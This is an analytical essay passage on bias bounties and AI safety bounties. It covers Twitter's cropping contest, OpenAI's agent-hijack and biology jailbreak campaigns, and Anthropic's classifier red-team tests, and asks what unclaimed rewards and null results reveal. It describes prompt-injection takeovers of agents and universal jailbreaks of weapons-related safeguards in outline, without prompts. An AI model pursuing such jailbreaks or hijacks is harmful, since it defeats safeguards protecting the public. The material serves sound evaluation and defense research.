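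The company was citing a null result, and a few striking pictures could not show whether the model was consistently biased. Twitter's researchers then ran a larger study. They joined random photos from two groups in pairs and recorded which photo the model chose. Its choices departed from equal treatment by 8% in favour of women over men and by 4% in favour of white people over Black people. In May 2021 Twitter published the study and its code. It also began showing photos of standard proportions uncropped on phones. It explained in *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021) that people, rather than a model, were best placed to decide how to crop a picture.

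After this change, Twitter (2021) invited anyone with a HackerOne account to look for further harms in the model between 30 July and 6 August, and released the model and cropping code again so that they could. Entrants had to describe a harm, explain why it mattered and supply code that reproduced it. One of the four judges, Peiter Zatko, was Twitter's head of security. The prizes totalled $7,000, with $3,500 for first place, $1,000 for second, $500 for third, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and most generalisable entries.

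The winners went well beyond what Twitter's study had measured:

- Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student, came first. He generated artificial faces and altered them to raise the model's saliency score, and found that it favoured faces that looked slim, young, light- or warm-skinned and stereotypically feminine.
- HALT AI, a company, came second with evidence that the model tended to crop out people with white or grey hair and people in wheelchairs.
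- Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher, came third by showing that it favoured English over Arabic text in memes.
- Vincenzo di Cicco, an engineer, won the prize for innovation by showing that it preferred emoji with lighter skin.
- An anonymous entrant won the prize for generalisability by showing that small amounts of padding around an image could change the crop.

The contest took a week. Its findings on age, disability and language are good evidence for the 2020 report's argument that outsiders notice things a company has not thought of. But the findings did not refute any claim Twitter was making at the time, because the company had already published evidence that the model was biased.

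### Scoring one entry

Anita Lilla Verő of Cambridge University entered *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, a study of wealth. She used photos of homes and possessions from Dollar Street, a collection that records each household's income, and paired pictures from the poorest and richest quarters in 31 categories, such as floors and toothpaste. The model tended to prefer poorer households' rooms, perhaps because they were more cluttered, and richer households' small objects, perhaps because they were shinier or carried logos.

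Twitter asked entrants to score their own work with its rubric. An entrant added up points for each type of harm, then multiplied the total by the sum of several factors. These are Verő's figures, which the judges may not have shared:

| Part of the score | Verő's values | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Types of harm | Stereotyping 20, under-representation 20, erasure 15, reputational harm 8 | 63 |
| Factors | Damage 1.2, affected users 1.3, likelihood 1.3, justification 1.0, clarity 1.5 | 6.3 |
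| Score before any points for creativity | 63 × 6.3 | 396.9 |

A sceptical judge might agree that the crops stereotype poor people and under-represent their possessions, but find the other two harms far-fetched. The base would then fall to 40 and the score would fall by more than a third, to 252, even though the experiment and its results were the same. Security teams argue about severity too, but they don't need a theory of harm to confirm that the researcher on GitHub could read someone else's private files.

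The remedies also differ. The 2020 report had warned that a learned bias may have no ready fix, and Twitter's main remedy was to crop fewer pictures. Kulynych raised another objection to the analogy after winning, commenting that much harmful technology does harm by design, in pursuit of engagement and profit, rather than by accident. A bounty for flaws does not cover harm from a system that works as its owner intended.

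### Harms to small groups

The rubric also gave more credit for harms that affected more users, which could draw bounty hunters away from severe harms to smaller groups. In a simpler scheme, a platform might multiply the severity of a harm, from one to ten, by the number of people affected. A crop that makes 50 million people look slightly worse, with a severity of one, would score 50 million. A crop that regularly cuts 500,000 wheelchair users out of their own photos, with a severity of ten, would score only 5 million, so a bounty hunter with one week to work would study the first problem.

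The Algorithmic Justice League, a US organisation that campaigns against harms from AI, objected that Twitter's rubric gave more points for harms that affected more users, so hunters might overlook harms to smaller groups. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) summarises the argument, using trans people as an example. The objection is sound in principle, but the number of users has little effect in Verő's calculation because it is one of five factors that she adds together. If her entry had earned 1.0 for affected users instead of 1.3, it would have scored 378 instead of 396.9, a drop of less than 5%. HALT AI also took second place with a finding about smaller groups, so such findings could still do well.

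Entrants also have to judge whom to count. Verő claimed 1.3 because the bias could affect all users. An entrant with a finding about wheelchair users could count only those users, or everyone who sees a timeline that leaves them out. The League asked for clearer definitions in the rubric and a better justification of its weights.

### A "relatively unimportant algorithm"

The League also sets out seven design levers for describing any bounty: whether the organisation under test has consented, how it pays researchers, when they may disclose findings, who may take part, who manages the programme, how long it lasts, and how much scope and access testers get. Twitter did well on disclosure because entrants could publish their findings on a set timetable without the company's approval. That is more freedom than OpenAI gives the evaluators now working inside it.

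The contest did less well on scope. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that scrutinises automated systems, praised the experiment but called the cropping model a "relatively unimportant algorithm". The models that ordered the timeline and targeted advertisements mattered far more, but they stayed closed. The League added that Twitter took little risk, because users had already exposed the cropping model's faults and the company had partly retired it.

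Critics also disagreed with the organisers about access. Kucenko and colleagues class the contest as "open box" because Twitter supplied the model and code. But they also cite an article by Lopez, who argued that entrants could feed in images and see scores, heat maps and crops without learning much about how the model worked. The winning entries show that this access was enough to measure bias, though explaining where the bias came from would have required more.

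According to Kayser-Bril, about 25 entrants received nothing. He thought $7,000 was modest and attributed the gap with security bounties to incentives, since the people a biased algorithm harms are often not its owner's paying customers, and regulators rarely punish the owner. The League objected that Twitter neither credited nor paid the users who had raised the problem in 2020. Lopez thought Twitter got cheap research and a stronger position in the debate about bias.

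The League's complaint about unpublished scores matters most for verification. Twitter released its rubric but not the judges' scores for the winners, so outsiders cannot check how the judges weighed one harm against another or whether the number of affected users decided any prize.

The organisers presented the contest as a first attempt to build a community like the one in computer security. They reported entries from around the world, some by people without expertise in machine learning, and Twitter concluded that it could not solve bias problems on its own. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and in early November it dismissed almost all of the ethics team that had run the contest, including its director, Rumman Chowdhury. Twitter, now X, has held no further public bias bounty.

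### Later bias bounties

Members of the team carried the idea elsewhere. Some founded a nonprofit called Bias Buccaneers, and Chowdhury went on to lead Humane Intelligence, which had helped to run the DEF CON red team. Kucenko and colleagues compare their contests with one by the US Department of Defense:

| Organiser and year | Task | Time allowed | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Build a model that labels artificial faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age | About six weeks | $16,000 |
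| Department of Defense, 2024 | Find biased answers from an open-source language model through a chat window | About six weeks | $24,000 |
| Humane Intelligence, 2024 (three contests) | Find gaps in data on harmful chatbot answers; detect extremist images; recommend sites for planting trees | Six weeks to two months each | $9,900 to $10,000 each |

The Department of Defense contest was the closest to Twitter's. Its winner, Keith Hoodlet, showed that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. The department also paid $250 to everyone who passed a qualifying stage, which partly addresses the complaint about unpaid work. But the model was open-source, and the contest did not test a claim the department had made about its own systems. In the Bias Buccaneers and Humane Intelligence contests, entrants mostly built models or worked with datasets.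 Such contests may be good training, but they provide hardly any evidence about a developer's product.

The market research firm Forrester predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties in 2022. Kucenko and colleagues found no company besides Twitter that had run one on its own AI tool. They discuss several possible reasons, including the fear that a bounty looks like an admission of bias and the risk that the findings would force a company to rebuild or withdraw a model.

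The search ended in November 2024, so the finding may be out of date. It covered only material in English and could also have missed private contests. Since 2024, Bugcrowd has sold a confidential bias-testing service in which selected researchers earn rewards for examining a customer's model. Customers would not have to tell the public they had used it.

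## Safety bounties and what an unclaimed reward shows

Few companies followed Twitter in running bias bounties, but several AI developers now run safety bounties on their own models. If nobody claims the prize, the developer may cite that as evidence that the model is safe. It is some evidence, and outsiders can estimate how strong it is if the developer publishes enough about the bounty.

### Scope decides which claim a bounty tests

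OpenAI began with a very broad scope. In 2022 it asked users to report problematic answers from ChatGPT, received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. Rethink Priorities' 2023 study, *AI Safety Bounties*, quotes no winning entries because OpenAI had not published any. One researcher interviewed for the study thought OpenAI's staff had learned nothing valuable from the winning entries, and mainly blamed the contest's design.

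OpenAI (2026) set much narrower terms for the public Safety Bug Bounty it launched on 25 March. Much of it concerns agents, which are AI systems that act for a user, for example by browsing the web. A hijack qualifies if an attacker's text can take over someone's agent and make it do something harmful or leak private information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. The bounty also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account restrictions.

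The 50% rule makes it easier for OpenAI's staff to reproduce a report, but it excludes some serious flaws. An attack that takes over one agent in ten earns nothing under the rule, yet a criminal who tried it on 1,000 agents could expect to control 100 of them. If a year passed without a valid report, OpenAI could say only that outsiders had reported no reliable hijacks, because reports of unreliable ones wouldn't count as valid.

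The public bounty also excludes jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of these. They look for a universal jailbreak, one prompting strategy that gets a guarded model to answer every question in a set it should refuse. The campaigns on biological risk began with OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered ChatGPT's agent. The terms of the later ones come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and a July notice from OpenAI (2026):

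| Model | Applications opened | Task for one jailbreak | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | April 2026 | Five questions on biology | $25,000, then $50,000 from July |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026, with no closing date | A fixed biology challenge | $50,000 |

If nobody won the GPT-5.5 reward, the result would support a claim only about attempts by the people OpenAI admitted, on five questions in one app. It would not support a claim about the same model in ChatGPT.

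Outsiders do not even have that result. OpenAI vets the entrants and requires them to sign non-disclosure agreements, which in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 campaigns covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July 2026, but OpenAI's notice still gave no results in late October. The notice for the GPT-5 campaign gave none in June 2026, nine months after testing began. OpenAI does not say in either notice how many people took part, how long they searched or whether anyone won.

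### An unclaimed reward as a price

The economic argument for treating bounties as evidence is older than AI safety bounties. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed a measure that would let buyers compare the security of software. This was the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw.

Suppose a company offers $20,000 for every new flaw, fixes each reported one, and keeps the offer open until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw with $5,000 of work would gain $15,000 by reporting it. If nobody does, Schechter concludes, the cost to break is at least $20,000. A successful claim instead puts a ceiling on the cost, because a criminal could presumably have bought the flaw from the tester for the same $20,000.

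A searcher has to do the work before she knows whether she will be paid. Let R be the reward, c her expected cost of finding a flaw, and q her chance of being paid for it, given that someone else may report it first or the company may reject it. Searching is worth her while only if qR is greater than c, so an unclaimed reward suggests that c is at least qR, which may be much less than R. With a reward of $25,000 and a 40% chance of payment, this minimum cost is $10,000. If she expects the company to find an excuse not to pay, the minimum is close to zero.

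Ozment's *Bug Auctions* (2004) examined what Schechter's scheme would need in practice. One problem was that people reporting bugs had to trust the company to pay them, since it could falsely call a report a duplicate. Schechter had proposed that an independent third party check reports and pay the rewards, and Ozment added that it should hold the money in escrow. In its biology campaigns, OpenAI decides at its discretion whether a partial success earns anything.

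The argument also depends on there being enough skilled people who can claim the reward. Learning a product takes time that a bounty doesn't pay for, so Ozment wanted companies to commit to a minimum duration or total payout. In an invitation-only campaign, the reward can remain unclaimed even though the cost to break is low, because a student who knows a cheap way to break the model may not have been invited.

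Someone else may also pay testers more than the developer does. Ozment warned that a tester could report a flaw, collect the reward and then sell the flaw to criminals before the company fixed it. He suggested withholding part of the reward if attackers used the flaw before the fix. Skilled testers can also choose other legal work, including at the same company. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional security flaw (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times its reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

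Even a sound floor might be of little use for judging the most dangerous attackers. Ozment's criminal wants money, so he would rather collect a legal reward than risk prison for the same sum. Someone who wants a biological weapon may have no interest in selling a jailbreak for $50,000, and a group with a budget of $1 million could spend more than $50,000 looking for one.

### What Google got for higher rewards

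In July 2024 Google raised the maximum reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010 for flaws in its most sensitive systems, and left rewards for the least sensitive unchanged. This gave a rare chance to see how bug hunters respond to larger rewards. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal data on 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported in 2023 and 2024, before AI tools greatly increased the number of reports sent to many bounties.

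The elasticity for each kind of bug is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of bugs. The monthly figures given here for the top tier are estimates based on its share of all bugs.

| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
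| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptional reports ("high merit") | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Most sensitive systems ("Tier 0") | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The total rose by 37%, but this is weak evidence that the higher rewards caused the rise. When Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, they estimated about ten extra bugs a month, with a 95% interval from eight fewer to 28 more. The evidence is stronger for the top tier, where they used the same method and estimated a statistically significant 2.3 extra bugs a month. Two Google programmes that had not changed their rewards had no comparable increase in valuable bugs. However, the top-tier numbers are small, so the interval around 7.24 is wide. Wang and colleagues also do not rule out other causes.

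The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive, and experienced researchers shifted their effort towards more valuable targets. So a company that doubles its reward may get better searchers without getting many more.

Before July 2024, Google received about one report every three months of a flaw in its top reward tier, which covers its most sensitive systems. After it tripled the maximum reward, people found several a month. Some of those flaws may have been new, but it seems likely that others had been there all along and weren't worth searching for at the old reward. The earlier scarcity of reports could therefore have misled an outsider into thinking that these systems had hardly any flaws left. A $25,000 reward for a jailbreak could likewise go unclaimed because it is too small to justify the search.

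Wang and colleagues also note that brokers who buy software exploits tend to offer far more than company bounties, sometimes by orders of magnitude, but only for certain kinds of flaw. The researchers could not verify whether the brokers had changed their prices during the study.

### No finds in 3,000 hours

Another way to measure effort is to count the hours spent searching, and Anthropic has published enough about its tests to do so. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited experienced jailbreakers to apply to test a new safeguard before its release. The reward for a new universal jailbreak was up to $15,000.

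Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which 183 participants tried to get past a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The safeguard consisted of classifiers, separate AI models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. To count as a universal jailbreak, an attack had to produce detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none found one.

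If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, and each hour is independent of the others, the chance of a null result like this one in a test of T hours is e^(−rT). This follows from dividing the test into n very short intervals. The chance of a find in any one interval is about rT/n, so the chance of no find in all n is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rT) as n grows.

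The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a test of this length would find nothing only 5% of the time:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/T.

With T at 3,000 hours, the limit is 3/3,000, or one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At any higher rate, testers would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one.

This limit is less useful for a popular product than for a single attacker. Someone who spent a 40-hour week on the prototype would have at most about a 4% chance of success. But if 1,000 people each did so, the limit would allow for as many as 40 finds. A single find might be enough to do harm if the finder shared it.

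Anthropic then opened a demo to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chat interactions trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them, one a team of two, got detailed answers to all eight. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and that another's jailbreak was a borderline case. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

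One find is consistent with the earlier limit of one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 3,700 hours would produce 3.7 finds on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. If the true rate had instead been one per 3,700 hours, the invited test would still have had a 44% chance of finding nothing, even though people could break the system.

The comparison is loose, however, because Anthropic had changed the system in between. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. The questions also differed, and participants in the demo quickly learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The grader also made mistakes, and Anthropic calculated that an improved version would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions.

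The hours are also not independent. The invited participants averaged about 16 hours each, and a person who spends 16 hours on variations of one idea has not run 16 separate tests. If skill matters more than time, it may be better to count people instead of hours. With no successes among 183 people, the upper limit on the share of similar people who would succeed is about 1.6%.

The rate probably wasn't constant either. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the demo's first five days, and then four people did in the last two. If participants had put in equal hours each day and succeeded at a constant rate, the chance of all four successes falling in those two days would be (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. They were probably learning as they went, so a determined attacker might do better in the third month than in the first. Ordinary software may be different. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security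 Holes a Good Idea* (2004) could not rule out that people find flaws in a program at a constant rate over long periods.

Estimates of cost also differ depending on whether they are based on the reward or the hours worked. If one of the invited participants had won the full $15,000, the group would have earned about $5 per hour worked. Many presumably took part out of interest or for reputation as well as money. If their time was worth $50 an hour, 1,000 hours would cost $50,000, more than three times the floor implied by the unclaimed reward. But Schechter's measure is the cost for the most efficient attacker, who may need far fewer hours than the average participant.

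In 2026 Anthropic introduced a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The same formula puts the upper limit on the rate at about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours, which is weaker than the 2024 limit because the test was shorter. Even if the rate were still one per 3,700 hours, testers would find no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours 63% of the time. So finding none is very weak evidence that the new system is harder to break than the old one.

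Anthropic has better evidence for that claim. In tests with human red-teamers, one part of the new design cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half. Anthropic also reports that the one serious find amounts to 0.005 per thousand queries, the lowest rate of any technique it has evaluated. The new system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the version Anthropic described in 2025. In a month of real use, it refused only 0.05% of harmless queries.

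Human hours are also becoming a less complete measure of effort. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it continues to search while the model is in use. There is no obvious way to convert GPU hours into human hours, because a program that tries a million versions of the same attack may explore fewer kinds of attack than one inventive tester does in an afternoon.

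### What outsiders learn when findings stay private

All of these calculations depend on figures that Anthropic chose to publish. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether hundreds of experts failed or somebody won and signed a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI may have doubled its biology reward to attract more searchers after a null result, or for other reasons. OpenAI could publish the hours and the number of successes without revealing a working jailbreak, as with a red team.

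Researchers who find a flaw outside such a campaign may have nowhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Nine of the ten policies that listed model extraction (copying a company's model) accepted reports of it, but only three of the 11 that listed jailbreaks accepted reports of those. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and that fully preventing them may be infeasible.

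These exclusions are understandable for a company that pays for flaws it can fix. But Piao and colleagues also found that most of the 320 real incidents they examined involving AI companies concerned harmful content, while the policies focused on technical vulnerabilities. A company could have an excellent bounty record and still have most of the problems that reach the news.

Researchers also need to know that the company won't punish them. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules. Piao and colleagues found some form of it in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. The difference may partly reflect how detailed the policies were, since the ones that mentioned AI were more thorough in nearly every respect. Without a safe harbor, a researcher who needs her account for work may avoid testing a model at all, and the company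 will receive fewer reports even though the model is no safer.

Even a company that makes this promise cannot waive the criminal law, and some material, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal to possess whatever the researcher's intentions. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only one gave guidance on such material, three accepted anonymous reports, and nine allowed public disclosure.

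Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that many AI researchers did not know about existing reporting channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company, often on a different form. OpenAI's bounty form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI had 53. Longpre and colleagues built a tool, FLARE-AI, that can send one report to several developers and public registries. This could help to show whether a flaw affects one company's models or everyone's, provided the recipients act on the report.

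### Testing models that are more dangerous

In 2023 Rethink Priorities raised a different concern about private bounties, that a researcher who might otherwise have published a striking example of dangerous behaviour could take the company's money and keep quiet. It therefore preferred that an independent organisation set the test, pay the rewards and publish by default every submission it judged safe to release.

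It also expressed doubt that bounties would remain worthwhile as models became more capable. A search for harmful behaviour could produce a dangerous answer or cause an accident, and participants might spread what they learned. Jailbreaking a weak model might at worst produce an offensive answer, but a strong model could give usable help with a weapon.

Rethink Priorities' answer was to review the risk every year, restrict access to trusted hunters where necessary and stop if even that became too dangerous. OpenAI restricts access to its biology campaigns in much the same way, by vetting participants. Restricting access reduces the chance that a bounty will help a criminal, but it also means fewer people can try to claim the reward. If ten invited experts leave a $50,000 reward unclaimed, the model may be hard to break, or the experts may have missed an attack that someone else would have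 tried.
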